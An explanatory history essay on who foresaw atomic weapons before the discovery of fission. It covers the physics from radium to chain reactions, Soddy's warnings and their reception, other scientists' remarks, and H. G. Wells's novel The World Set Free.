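# Who foresaw atomic weapons before fission, and how their warnings were received

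## What was known about the energy in atoms before 1939?

Scientists in the early twentieth century used the term "atomic energy" for the energy held inside atoms, which physicists now call nuclear energy. From 1903 onwards, a few chemists, physicists, novelists and politicians warned that someone might turn it into a weapon. Most of the leading physicists who commented replied that nobody could release it. The argument lasted thirty-five years, until two chemists in Berlin found in December 1938 that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. In August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with bombs that split atoms.

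Both sides often ran together three claims, which rested on different evidence and became known at different times:

- Atoms hold vast energy. Measurements on radium had established this by 1903, at least for the radioactive elements.
- There is a means of release, a process that would free the energy quickly and in quantity. Nobody knew of one until 1939.
- The release can work as a bomb. Physicists argued this out on paper between 1939 and 1941.

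A physicist in 1910 could be certain that atoms contained energy and still have no reason to expect a way to release it, let alone a bomb.

### The heat of radium

In 1896 the French physicist Henri Becquerel discovered that uranium gives off rays that pass through black paper, mark photographic plates and make air conduct electricity. The rays did not weaken with time, and nobody knew what caused them. Two years later Marie and Pierre Curie extracted two far more radioactive elements, polonium and radium, from uranium ore.

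Rays carry energy, and in 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured how much radium gives off. Curie (1904), in *Recent research on radioactivity*, described a version of the experiment simple enough for a classroom. Two identical vacuum flasks each held a thermometer, one with 0.7 grams of radium bromide and the other with an inactive salt. The thermometer beside the radium always read three degrees higher. A more careful measurement, based on how much ice the radium melted, gave 80 calories per gram of radium per hour, which is enough to melt the radium's own weight of ice. Radium keeps producing heat at this rate with no visible change in itself, which no chemical reaction does.

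For a year or two, physicists knew how much heat radium gave off, but its source was still open to dispute. In his Nobel lecture, *Radioactive substances, especially radium*, Curie (1905) set out two possibilities. Radium might be capturing some unknown radiation that fills space, or the energy might come from the radium itself, in which case its atoms must be turning into atoms of other elements. Ernest Rutherford, a New Zealand physicist then working in Montreal, and the chemist Frederick Soddy had already built a full theory on the idea that the atoms change. According to Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, most physicists accepted it quickly, but researchers in the Paris laboratories held out because they disliked committing themselves to unseen causes. By 1905 Curie granted that the theory explained more, including the helium that radium steadily produces.

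In *Radioactive Change*, a paper of May 1903, Rutherford and Soddy estimated the total energy radium releases as it decays. Radium emits heavy particles called alpha particles, later identified as helium nuclei. Rutherford and Soddy calculated the energy of each particle from its speed and charge, then allowed for at least five successive disintegrations per atom. They concluded that a gram of radium must give out at least 100 million calories before it is spent. Burning hydrogen in oxygen, the most energetic chemical reaction known for its weight, releases about 4,000 calories per gram of water produced. They estimated that radium releases at least 20,000 times as much energy per gram as that reaction, and possibly a million times as much. The estimate held up well. In 1921 the American physicist Robert Millikan said that radium gives out 300,000 times as much energy as burning the same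 weight of coal, according to Science News' *How understanding nature made the atomic bomb inevitable* (2020).

Physicists measure such energies in electron volts. One electron volt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. Forming a molecule of water releases about 3 electron volts, while each of Rutherford and Soddy's alpha particles carried about 6 million.

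Radium behaves chemically like its neighbours in the periodic table, so Rutherford and Soddy saw no reason to think that only radioactive elements held a large store of energy. They inferred that ordinary atoms probably held as much, but that it stayed hidden because those atoms did not change. This was a reasonable argument from analogy, but measurements of radium's heat had not proved it. Rutherford added in his 1904 textbook that a small quantity of matter would yield enormous energy if anyone learned to control the rate of disintegration (quoted in Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986, *Nuclear Fission*). Nobody had learned to do so, and each radioactive element decays at its own fixed pace. Radium's pace spreads its energy over thousands of years.

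### Mass, the nucleus and Aston's weights

Albert Einstein's 1905 paper *Does the Inertia of a Body Depend upon Its Energy-Content?* showed from theory that a body that gives off energy *L* loses mass equal to *L*/*c*², where *c* is the speed of light. Since *c*² is enormous, a tiny amount of mass corresponds to a great deal of energy. Einstein suggested radium salts as a possible test, though even there the effect is minute. A gram of radium gives off about 100 calories of heat an hour, which reduces its mass by about forty billionths of a gram in a year. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, one kilogram of matter turned wholly into energy would yield 25 billion kilowatt hours, while burning a kilogram of coal yields 8.5 kilowatt hours. The equation gives the most energy that matter could yield, but not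 a way to release it. Fission later converted about one part in a thousand of the mass into energy.

The next discovery showed where in the atom the energy sits. In Manchester in 1909, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin metal foils. According to Kragh, platinum deflected about one in 8,000 of them by more than 90 degrees. Rutherford (1911) concluded in *The Scattering of α and β Particles by Matter* that each atom has a tiny, massive, charged centre, the nucleus, which is about ten thousand times narrower than the atom. Chemical reactions rearrange only the electrons outside the nucleus, so furnaces and chemical explosives do not release the greater store of energy inside it. The nucleus is also very hard to hit, because it is tiny and its positive charge repels other positive particles.

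Rutherford (1919), in *Collisions of α Particles with Light Atoms*, reported that alpha particles passing through nitrogen produced fast hydrogen nuclei. The alpha particles had turned nitrogen atoms into oxygen, only a few at a time. This was the first forced transmutation, the deliberate change of one element into another.

Francis Aston at Cambridge was weighing atoms with the mass spectrograph, an instrument that sorts them by mass. The masses were very close to whole numbers, but the small departures turned out to matter most. Four hydrogen atoms, at 1.008 units each, weigh 4.032, while one helium atom weighs almost exactly 4. The missing 0.032 is the mass defect, and by Einstein's equation it corresponds to about 30 million electron volts for each helium atom formed. Aston told the British Association in 1922, in a speech that Badash and colleagues reprint, that the hydrogen in a pint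 of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed. He based the figure on good measurements, but had no way to turn hydrogen into helium.

More weighings filled in the rest of the table. For a nucleus with *Z* protons and *N* neutrons (the uncharged particles that physicists recognised in 1932), the binding energy, expressed as mass, is

*B* = *ZM*ₚ + *NM*ₙ − *M*

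where *M*ₚ and *M*ₙ are the masses of a single proton and neutron and *M* is the mass of the whole nucleus. The larger *B* is for each particle, the more tightly the nucleus holds together. As the Smyth Report explains, binding per particle climbs steeply through the light elements, levels off around mass 60, near nickel, and then slowly declines towards uranium. Energy therefore comes from joining light nuclei or from breaking very heavy ones. Nuclei near nickel have almost nothing to give either way, so the guess of 1903 that all elements resemble radium was too generous about what anyone could extract from them.

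### From the neutron to fission

James Chadwick identified the neutron in 1932 in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge. It weighs about as much as a proton but has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it, and even a slow neutron can enter the heaviest of them. Free neutrons were hard to obtain because they come only from nuclear reactions. To make them, a laboratory needed either radium, which was scarce, or a beam of fast particles, which consumed more energy than the reactions released.

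The same laboratory produced the best test yet of Einstein's equation. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built a machine that accelerated protons through hundreds of thousands of volts and fired them at lithium. A lithium nucleus that absorbed a proton split into two alpha particles with a combined energy of about 17 million electron volts. The Smyth Report gives the total mass as 8.0241 units before the reaction and 8.0056 after, and the missing mass matches the measured energy to within two per cent.

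By the same calculation, a gram of hydrogen reacting completely with seven grams of lithium would yield half a million kilowatt hours. Yet the experiment used far more energy than it released because, as Badash and colleagues point out, only a tiny fraction of the protons struck a nucleus, and the machine had to accelerate all of them. More fundamentally, the reaction could not sustain itself. Coal keeps burning because each burning piece heats the next one enough to light it, but a lithium nucleus that broke up did not make its neighbours break up, so the reaction stopped when the beam did.

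In 1934 Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot in Paris made some light elements radioactive by bombarding them with alpha particles. The elements kept emitting radiation after the bombardment stopped. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome then bombarded one element after another with neutrons, including uranium, the heaviest then known. The products from uranium were baffling, and Fermi believed he had made a new element, number 93, when he had in fact split uranium. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, traces the mistake to a belief, shared by almost everyone and well supported by theory, that a struck nucleus could emit nothing heavier than an alpha particle. The German chemist Ida Noddack objected at once that the uranium might have broken into large pieces, but Fermi did not follow up her suggestion.

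In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin showed that uranium bombarded with neutrons contained barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, worked out the reason over Christmas with her nephew Otto Frisch. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. In uranium, the electrical repulsion between protons almost cancels the surface tension that holds the drop together, so one extra neutron can make it wobble until it pinches in two, a process called fission. In January 1939 Frisch detected the fragments and their energy, about 200 million electron volts for each split nucleus.

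The energy released by fission could have been calculated before fission was discovered. Particles in medium-weight nuclei are more tightly bound than those in uranium by a little under a million electron volts each, and a uranium nucleus has 238 of them. Pearson notes that the formula for nuclear masses worked out in 1935 and 1936 already implied this energy release, though nobody seems to have appreciated it until after the discovery.

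| Event | Energy released (electron volts) |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen form one molecule of water | about 3 |
| A radium atom emits one alpha particle (1903 estimate) | about 6 million |
| A proton breaks up a lithium nucleus | about 17 million |
| Four hydrogen atoms become one helium atom | about 30 million |
| A neutron splits a uranium nucleus | about 200 million |

### The chain reaction and critical mass

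Even 200 million electron volts is very little energy by everyday standards. Lifting an apple one metre would take the energy of about thirty billion fissions. Fission mattered because it could keep itself going. Heavy nuclei contain proportionally more neutrons than medium ones, so the fragments of a uranium nucleus have too many. If uranium-238, the common form, split exactly in half, each piece would be a palladium nucleus of mass 119, but the heaviest stable palladium nucleus has mass 110. Some of the surplus escapes as secondary neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a chain reaction, each nuclear event causes at least one more. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had described the idea in a patent application in 1934, but until 1939 nobody knew of a reaction that could sustain one. By June 1940, according to the Smyth Report, physicists generally knew that each fission releases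 between one and three neutrons on average.

If two neutrons from every fission each split another nucleus, the number of fissions doubles with each generation. After 80 doublings it reaches 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is the number of atoms in roughly half a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. According to *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* (Reed, 2017), a neutron in a mass of that metal travels for about ten billionths of a second before it causes a fission, so 80 generations take less than a millionth of a second. Nearly all the energy is released in the last few generations. The fortieth doubling gives enough heat to warm a teaspoon of water by a degree or two, while the eightieth gives the equivalent of about 9,000 tons of TNT.

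Not every neutron causes a fission. *Statement Of The Problem*, the second chapter of the Smyth Report, lists three other outcomes: the neutron escapes through the surface, uranium absorbs it without splitting, or an impurity absorbs it. Whether the reaction grows depends on how many neutrons from each fission, on average, cause another. If the average is 0.9, a thousand fissions dwindle to nothing within eighty generations, whereas at 1.1 the number grows about two-thousandfold over the same period.

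A larger lump of fissile material loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because neutrons escape through the surface, which grows as the square of the radius, while fissions occur throughout the volume, which grows as the cube. A sphere with twice the radius has four times the surface but eight times the volume. The critical mass is the amount of material below which so many neutrons escape that any chain reaction dies out, and above which the reaction grows. This is why a piece of uranium-235 can lie harmlessly on a bench while a larger piece cannot.

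This knowledge was not enough to build a bomb. Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the rest, nearly all uranium-238, absorbs many neutrons without splitting. By 1940 nobody had separated the isotopes of any element except hydrogen on a large scale. The chain reaction in a bomb also has to complete most of its doublings before the heat blows the core apart. By Reed's account, an expansion of about a centimetre is enough to stop the reaction in a core of two critical masses. Physicists could only guess at the critical mass. In Birmingham in March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls put it at about a pound of uranium-235, and *Statement Of The Problem* records that the usual range that summer was one to a hundred kilograms. The true value is 52 kilograms, more than a hundred times Frisch and Peierls's estimate, but their memorandum led to the British report of July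 1941 that set out how a bomb could be built and what industry it would need.

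## Which scientists warned of atomic weapons before 1932, and on what grounds?

In May 1903, the month he and Rutherford published their estimate of radium's energy, Soddy wrote in the *Contemporary Review* that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", perhaps waiting only for a suitable detonator to return it to chaos. He was 25, and Badash and colleagues regard him as the first person to draw public attention to the possible dangers of the new science. Over the next two decades, several other eminent scientists made similar remarks. Only some of these were warnings, although short quotations make them all look prophetic. In context, others expressed hope, Rutherford and Fermi were joking, and Pierre Curie was talking about a different danger.

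### Detonators and burns

Soddy argued by analogy with gun-cotton, which is fairly stable until a small detonator makes the whole charge explode. He and Rutherford had inferred that ordinary atoms held about as much energy as radium atoms. If so, the right detonator could make the whole planet explode. The energy estimate rested on measurement and a reasonable inference, but the detonator was pure conjecture. Soddy recognised that radioactive atoms, unlike the molecules of a chemical explosive, do not set off their neighbours when they break up. He described this lack of a chain reaction in a book and a Manchester lecture, both in 1904, thirty years before Szilard's patent application.

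Rutherford played with the same idea in a 1903 conversation with the Cambridge physicist William Whetham, suggesting that a proper detonator might start "an explosive wave of atomic disintegration" and turn the whole globe into helium. Whetham printed the remark in January 1904 and called it a nightmare of the scientific imagination. Badash and colleagues describe it as playful, though it became associated with Rutherford as the notion that some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe. His serious treatment of the subject, in his 1904 textbook, discussed energy in general and did not mention weapons.

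Freedman, in *Frederick Soddy and the Practical Significance of Radioactive Matter*, lists a lecture on radium that Soddy gave to the Corps of Royal Engineers, which the corps printed in its professional papers in 1904. Soddy told the soldiers that whoever controlled the lever by which nature so sparingly releases the energy in matter would possess a weapon that could destroy the earth. He added that the earth's survival so far was a good sign that nature would guard her secret. Rutherford reassured a friend in much the same way in 1922. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the earth's survival shows only that ordinary conditions do not make matter explode, and physicists were planning to create extraordinary ones.

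In his Nobel lecture of June 1905, Pierre Curie said that radium could become very dangerous in criminal hands. He said this just after describing the injuries radium causes, and it was not a prophecy of the bomb. He explained that someone who carried a few centigrams of a radium salt in a pocket for a few hours would feel nothing, but a fortnight later the skin would redden, and then a sore would open that was very hard to heal. Longer exposure could bring paralysis and death, so people had to transport radium in thick lead boxes.

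*The Strand Magazine* of January 1904 quoted another man in Paris with a similar idea, who had no doubt that a kilogram of radium could kill the city's population if they came within its influence. He described weeks without symptoms, then peeling skin, blindness and paralysis, in a passage reproduced in *Fifty Years Before the Atom Bomb*. Both he and Curie had a poison in mind. Curie's lecture mentioned explosives only as a comparison, citing Alfred Nobel's inventions, which had done wonderful work but had also served the "great criminals who are leading the peoples towards war". Curie ended by agreeing with Nobel that new discoveries would do more good than harm. His warning about radiation was sound and rested on direct evidence, unlike the warnings about detonation.

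### Soddy's hopes before the war

For about ten years after 1903, Soddy wrote far more about the benefits of atomic energy than about its dangers. His first popular article on the uses of radium, in July 1903, dealt with medicine and industry and reached artificial transmutation only in its last paragraph, according to Sclove's *From Alchemy to Atomic War* (1989), the fullest study of how Soddy's views developed. By 1906 he was telling scientists that power would be the most important application. The British had worried about exhausting their coal since the 1860s, and Soddy heard a good deal about the problem from George Beilby, an industrial chemist and advocate of fuel economy whose daughter he married in 1908.

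Early that year Soddy gave six free public lectures in Glasgow, which became his best-known book. The fourth edition, *The Interpretation of Radium and the Structure of the Atom* (Soddy, 1922), describes how he showed his audience a bottle holding about a pound of uranium oxide, worth about a pound sterling. He told them that the fourteen ounces of uranium in it held as much energy as at least 160 tons of coal, and that a ton of uranium could light London for a year. But uranium takes thousands of millions of years to give up its energy, so that energy was practically worthless unless someone could speed up its release.

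Soddy saw that speeding up radioactive decay and transmuting elements were the same problem. He reasoned that making an ounce of gold from silver would probably consume the energy of hundreds of tons of coal, while making gold by breaking down a heavier element would release so much energy that the gold would hardly matter. A people with this power, he wrote, could "transform a desert continent, thaw the frozen poles" and turn the world into a Garden of Eden. He admitted that nobody had any hint of how to begin. He kept that sentence when he revised the book in 1920, although Rutherford had reported the forced transmutation of nitrogen a year earlier and a later chapter of the same edition covers it.

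In 1908, the closest Soddy came to a warning was a speculation about prehistory. Alchemists had used Ouroboros, a serpent eating its own tail, as a symbol of matter, and Soddy thought it fitted remarkably well with a universe in which atoms break down in one place and build up again in another. The legend of the philosopher's stone, which could both transmute metals and prolong life, seemed to him to express the new physics almost exactly. He preferred to believe that these were echoes of a lost race that had mastered atomic energy and then fallen. Sclove found that the first edition of the book blamed the fall on a single mistake, after which nature became the master again, with disastrous consequences. Later editions said it happened "for some unknown reason".

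William Ramsay, the chemist with whom Soddy had shown that radium produces helium, said in his 1911 presidential address to the British Association that if radium gave out its energy as fast as gun-cotton does, "we should have an undreamt-of explosive". If people could control the rate, he added, they would have a useful source of power. He cautioned against hoping for too much because there was so little radium, and said the future of the human race would be altered only if some catalyst could speed up changes in the common elements. Ramsay mentioned the explosive in passing, to show how much energy radium held, and did not sound alarmed.

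### The Aberdeen address

Soddy became a professor at Aberdeen in 1914, just as the war emptied the university of students and turned its laboratories over to military work. Sclove dates the start of Soddy's change of heart a little earlier. At Beilby's house, Soddy had heard serious political argument for the first time and come away supporting votes for women and Irish home rule, and there was widespread labour unrest in Glasgow at the time. Then Wells (1914) gave him a vivid picture of atomic war in *The World Set Free*, a novel dedicated to *The Interpretation of Radium*.

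Before 1914 chemists had learned to fix nitrogen from the air, which promised cheap fertiliser. During the First World War, Germany used the process to make explosives. Soddy had enjoyed the technical side of his own war research, but he came to feel that it was all being used for destruction.

On 17 November 1915, Soddy addressed the Aberdeen branch of the Independent Labour Party, a socialist party, in a talk published in *Science and Life* (Soddy, 1920). He told his listeners that radioactive matter gives out nearly a million times as much energy as the same weight of anything people had used before. He said nobody would be able to release that energy at will until they had learned to transmute elements at will, which might take many years or even centuries.

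Then he asked them to suppose that it had happened. He welcomed the prospect of getting as much energy from a pound of such material as from burning 150 tons of coal, but said that the same pound could also do the work of 150 tons of dynamite. He asked them to imagine the present war with such an explosive. He thought an immediate discovery unlikely but not impossible, and hoped that nobody would make it until people understood what it involved. The discovery might come in time for the "use or destruction, let us say, of the next generation".

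Hiroshima came thirty years later, but Soddy deserves little credit for the apparent accuracy of his date, because he had allowed for anything between the next day and several centuries. His reasoning about war was better. Some people had believed that modern weapons made war impossible. The war in progress had refuted them, so Soddy concluded that no later weapon, "however world-shattering", would end war by itself either. In another talk that year, he told the Workers' Educational Association that humanity was not yet fit to be trusted with the powers science had already given it.

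His remedy was political and rather modest. He compared war to disease, which no doctor tries to abolish all at once, and proposed that people first work out how to prevent wars like the one then being fought, between nations that had recently been friends and equals. He did not ask anyone to stop or hide research. He also suggested nothing specific to atomic energy, though it is hard to see what he could have suggested when there was no process to control.

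His figure can now be checked. A uranium atom releases about 52 million electron volts in the whole series of decays that ends in lead, and about 200 million if it splits. For a pound of material this works out as follows:

| One pound of material | Equivalent in burning coal | Equivalent in high explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Soddy's figure, 1915 | 150 tons | 150 tons |
| Uranium decaying completely to lead | about 300 tons | about 2,000 tons of TNT |
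| Uranium-235 splitting completely | about 1,200 tons | about 9,000 tons of TNT |

Soddy's figure for coal was within a factor of two, which was good for the measurements of the day. His figure for dynamite, the most frightening number in the address, was far too low because he assumed that a ton of explosive releases as much energy as a ton of coal. Coal releases several times as much by weight, because it takes its oxygen from the air while an explosive has to carry its own. His own coal figure implied about a thousand tons of explosive.

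Soddy was right that heavy elements might one day yield a devastating explosive, but he was wrong about the process. He expected someone to find a way to speed up natural decay, which nobody has ever done to any useful degree. Atomic bombs rely on fission, a different process that releases about four times as much energy per atom as the whole series of decays.

### After the First World War

After the war, more scientists spoke of the destructive uses of atomic energy. Charles Parsons, the engineer who invented the modern steam turbine, gave the British Association's presidential address in 1919. According to Badash and colleagues, he welcomed new sources of power but feared their uncontrolled use, giving the example that radium releasing all its energy at once would equal 2.5 million times its weight in TNT. Soddy's coal figure, converted correctly, gives almost exactly the same result.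 In the same year, the physicist Oliver Lodge looked forward to a fuel without ash, dirt or smoke. He conceded that it might cause an occasional explosion but thought it well worth having.

Arthur Eddington, the Cambridge astrophysicist, had a better reason than most for thinking that atomic energy could be released. In 1920 he argued that the stars must draw on a vast source of energy to keep shining, most likely the energy set free when four hydrogen atoms combine into one of helium. If so, atomic energy was already being released in nature, though this required the conditions inside a star. Eddington wondered whether people would one day use this energy "for the well-being of the human race—or for its suicide". He was right about the stars, and his remark about suicide was a real warning, though he made it as an aside in an address on astronomy.

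Francis Aston, whose measurements Eddington had relied on, was much more cheerful. In a 1922 speech, he said that the energy in a pint of water could drive the *Mauretania* across the Atlantic. He added that the reaction releasing this energy might run out of control, detonate all the water on earth and turn the planet into a new star, but he found this interesting rather than likely enough to take seriously. A newspaper had recently suggested that scientists suppress any results that might lead to the release of atomic energy. Aston replied that the "more elderly and apelike of our prehistoric ancestors" had no doubt grumbled about cooked food and pointed out the terrible dangers of fire.

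Aston's joke about fire is funny, but it is a poor argument because it shows only that some fears of new discoveries are foolish, not that the fear of atomic energy was. In the passage that Badash and colleagues reprint, Aston also considered only an accidental release of the energy, not a deliberate one in a chosen place. He could have argued more strongly against suppression by pointing out that nobody knew which results would lead to a release, and therefore which ones to suppress.

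In Russia, the mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would certainly gain the use of atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. He asked whether they would know how to use it for good and not for self-destruction, and he told scientists to consider themselves responsible for the consequences of their discoveries. His statement is the clearest warning of these after Soddy's, but it contains the least physics, since he gave no reason for his certainty beyond the general advance of science.

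Enrico Fermi, who ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942, was 21 and almost unknown when he wrote an appendix to an Italian book on relativity, published in 1923. He considered the equivalence of mass and energy more important than the fashionable puzzles about space and time, and calculated that a gram of matter holds more energy than a thousand-horsepower engine delivers in three years. He did not expect anyone to release this energy soon, and said this was just as well, because the explosion would begin by blowing to pieces the physicist who had the misfortune to find out how.

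J. B. S. Haldane, a British biochemist, used the most violent language. In a 1924 lecture, he said that if people could use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save humanity from "complete and peremptory annihilation". But the lecture defended chemical warfare, and he brought up atomic energy to make poison gas look humane. He thought that existing methods of bombarding atoms were inadequate and that success would come only after people had travelled to the moon, but the first moon landing came 24 years after the atomic bomb.

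### Did Soddy see further than the others?

Many scientists knew what Soddy knew about radium, but none worried about it as early or for as long. Sclove argues that the difference came from influences outside science: Soddy's interest in alchemy, his politics, his reading of Wells, his experience of the war, and a strong sense of duty from a Calvinist upbringing he had otherwise rejected.

Soddy dismissed alchemy as "a mental aberration" in lectures on the history of chemistry that he began giving at McGill University in Montreal in the autumn of 1900. During that academic year he learned from the physicists there that atoms might have parts, and he changed his mind. In an unpublished essay he described transmutation as the one ultimate goal of chemistry. That autumn he began working with Rutherford on a gas given off by thorium, and when he found it was chemically inert, he concluded thorium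 was turning into another element. He later recalled a feeling "greater than joy", as if he had been chosen from all the chemists of all ages. Sclove thinks Soddy wrote the essay before this discovery and that alchemy prepared him to recognise what he saw, but grants that the evidence on the date is not conclusive.

Even if Sclove is right that alchemy helped Soddy make a discovery, it doesn't follow that it helped him predict the bomb. Soddy knew that atoms hold a great deal of energy from measurements that Rutherford and Curie had too. His belief that somebody would release it came partly from the past successes of science and partly from his idea of a lost race, which by Sclove's own account helped sustain his confidence. In 1906 he declared that nothing remained but imitation, improvement and control. Over the next nine years physicists learned about the nucleus and isotopes but found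 no clue to a means of releasing the energy, and Soddy stayed just as sure that one would come. Since his confidence didn't respond to this lack of progress, it isn't much evidence about the physics. The same habit of mind led him to place atomic energy in prehistory as well as in the future.

Politics and the war improved Soddy's forecast, but only the part about how people would use atomic energy. In 1908 he had assumed that once scientists released it, everyone would share the benefit. By 1915 he had watched governments turn a process for making fertiliser into a source of explosives, and had seen that the horror of modern weapons did not stop the fighting. These were good reasons to expect that states would use an atomic explosive if they had one. Wells's novel seems to have made Soddy think the matter through, though it was not evidence. He did not accept its happy ending, in which the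 survivors set up a world government.

Parsons, Eddington and Vernadsky all raised the same fear between 1919 and 1922, and there is no sign that alchemy influenced any of them. Before 1914, Ramsay spoke of an undreamt-of explosive without seeming troubled. This suggests that the war was the main cause of the fear, for Soddy as for the others. Of Sclove's thesis, only the claim about commitment still seems right. Parsons and Eddington made a remark and went back to work, while Soddy reorganised much of his life around the problem. But his persistence is not evidence that he judged the danger accurately. If uranium did not give off secondary neutrons, a historian could have used the same alchemy, novel and sense of duty to explain why a fine chemist believed something false.

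### How people took him

The wonders of radium seem to have drawn Soddy's early audiences. When he lectured in Perth, Western Australia, in 1904, the Coolgardie Miner's *Theories Regarding Radium* reported the lecture at length because it would interest people in mining, under headings about the creation of gold, the earth's heat and its age. Soddy's book *The Interpretation of Radium* went through four editions by 1920 and appeared in several translations. By 1913 The Spectator's review, also titled *The Interpretation of Radium*, was explaining the successive changes from uranium to lead as settled knowledge. His colleagues had fully accepted his science, which had once seemed as fantastic as his prophecies.

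Few people took up the warning. As Sclove remarks, Soddy spoke openly of atomic explosives in the middle of a war, and the British government paid no attention. This was reasonable, since there was nothing to keep secret. When he accepted the 1921 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Soddy said that scientists shared the blame for the recent catastrophe because they had not understood how their work affected society. Some scientists noticed his political articles in *Nature*, and his remarks on atomic energy occasionally drew a public endorsement or rebuttal. The American physicist Robert Millikan attacked him around 1930 for raising a hobgoblin.

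By then Soddy was giving most of his energy to economics. He had wanted to find out why useful inventions produced "nothing but misery, frustration and war", and he came to blame the monetary system. This idea had some connection to his chemistry, since he had already suggested in the Aberdeen address that energy and wealth might be two aspects of the same thing. But his monetary theories were unorthodox and won only occasional attention, and Sclove concludes that his public credibility suffered as he moved away from research.

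His manner did not help. In the preface to *Science and Life* he said he had paid "no mock deference" to conventional thought, and he filled the appendix with complaints about how his university and a charitable trust handled money meant for science. Badash and colleagues write that his nastiness to people often obscured his compassion for humanity. In 1935 he led a failed campaign to make the Royal Society more democratic.

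Frederick Soddy's reputation as a critic of the banks cannot explain why so few people acted on his 1915 warning, since his reputation as a chemist was still rising and he had not yet turned to economics. It may have mattered more in the 1930s, when there was more to warn about and he was best known for his attacks on the banks, though he had been warning of atomic weapons longer than any other scientist. His opinions on money had no bearing on whether uranium could explode, but listeners who didn't know the physics might well have judged his warnings by them.

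In the week after Japan surrendered in 1945, Soddy wrote that during the First World War he had often expressed the fervent hope that nobody would make this discovery before nations had learned to use science for creative ends. The Aberdeen address, in print since 1920, supports his recollection.

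## What did novelists and politicians add?

In the early spring of 1913, the novelist H. G. Wells read Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium* in the Swiss Alps. According to Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb* (2013), Wells asked friends for more information about radioactivity and around May began a story with the working title *The Atom Frees the World*. The novel came out in January 1914 as *The World Set Free* and gave the atomic bomb its name.

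Sclove points out that Wells reuses Soddy's lectures near the beginning of the novel, in places almost word for word. A professor in Edinburgh shows a packed hall a bottle of uranium oxide like the one Soddy had used in Glasgow, and says that if he could release its energy in an instant, "it would blow us and everything about us to fragments". Wells went on to imagine a war fought with such explosives. Soddy, according to Farmelo, had remarked in passing, on the fourth page of his book, that radioactive energy would make a far more powerful explosive than dynamite.

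### Wells's atomic war

In the novel, a chemist called Holsten makes a speck of bismuth disintegrate in London in 1933. It explodes, blisters his chest and leaves a radioactive gas that turns into gold. He walks about the city in dread the next day, feeling "like an imbecile who has presented a box full of loaded revolvers" to a nursery. He considers hiding his results and leaving them to a secret society of wise men until the world is ready, but decides this would be useless because somebody else would make the discovery within twenty years.

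In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a practical atomic engine takes twenty years to develop. From 1953 atomic engines replace steam and petrol, and a car can run 37 miles for a penny. No government has prepared for the effects. Patent-holders grow rich while millions of miners and steel workers lose their jobs, and the engines produce so much gold as waste that prices rise everywhere.

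In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), war breaks out in 1956 between the Central European powers and an alliance of France, Britain and the Slav states. Airmen drop atomic bombs on the Allied headquarters in Paris, a French crew bombs Berlin the same night, and more bombs breach the dykes of Holland. Other countries then attack their neighbours for fear of being attacked first. By the spring of 1959, atomic fires are burning in nearly two hundred places. A French ambassador persuades the surviving rulers to meet above Lake Maggiore, where they form a single government for the world.

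Each of Wells's bombs is a ball of an artificial element, Carolinum, which releases its energy gradually: half in seventeen days, half of the remainder in the next seventeen, and so on. It melts its way into the ground and erupts like a small volcano for weeks, months or years. The airman starts it by biting off a celluloid stud, which lets air reach a chemical that makes the outer layer radioactive. That layer releases more of the same chemical, which activates more of the ball. Soddy had pointed out in 1904 that radioactive atoms do not set off their neighbours. Wells invented a substance that made them do so, putting something like a chain reaction into a story twenty years before Szilard's patent application.

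The slow burning was a reasonable deduction from Soddy's work. A radioactive substance decays in proportion to how much of it is left, so merely speeding up the decay would produce intense, lasting heat rather than a single explosion. If a pound of material had Carolinum's half-life and held as much energy as a pound of uranium releases in decaying to lead, it would give out about four million watts at first, and over the first day about as much energy as 80 tons of TNT. Wells was less careful about weight. His bombs are two feet across, and a solid ball of uranium that size would weigh more than two tons, yet the airman lifts one over the side of the aeroplane by hand.

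### Inference and luck

The date of Holsten's discovery looks uncanny, because Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Set beside what happened, Wells's dates are a mixed lot:

| Event | In the novel | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a means of release | 1933 | 1938–39 |
| Atomic energy enters general use | 1953 | 1954 (first power station to supply a public grid) |
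| Atomic bombs fall on cities | 1956 | 1945 |

Nothing in the physics of 1913 pointed to any of these years. In a 1921 preface, Wells said he had delayed the war partly to give his chemist time, and that even 2056 might not be too late a date for the release of atomic energy. The novel's dates are also inconsistent, since French factories produce thirty thousand atomic aeroplanes in 1943, ten years before anyone has an atomic engine. So 1933 was a lucky guess. Wells had guessed poorly on other subjects. Farmelo recalls that in 1901 he expected aeroplanes "very probably before 1950" and could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocate its crew and sink.

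Wells predicted better when he had evidence to reason from. By 1913 aeroplanes were already flying, and the power of explosives had grown faster than people's ability to escape them. He concluded that attackers would have an overwhelming advantage, would aim at the enemy's headquarters and would be tempted to strike first. Strategists had the same worries after 1945. He also foresaw battlefields "sprinkled with radiant matter" long after the war, because radioactivity never quite decays to zero. Bombs that explode near the ground do contaminate it, but Hiroshima and Nagasaki had little lasting contamination because the bombs exploded high in the air. Predicting which powers would fight on each side took no special foresight, since the alliances already existed.

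Wells was most wrong about who could make the bombs. In the novel, bands of patriots and adventurers go on making them with simple apparatus after their governments have collapsed, and any man can carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. Real atomic bombs need uranium-235 or plutonium, which take a large industry to produce, and only states have ever built them. Wells also expected private firms to develop atomic engines first and soldiers to adapt the discovery later. Instead, a secret government project produced the bomb, and power stations followed.

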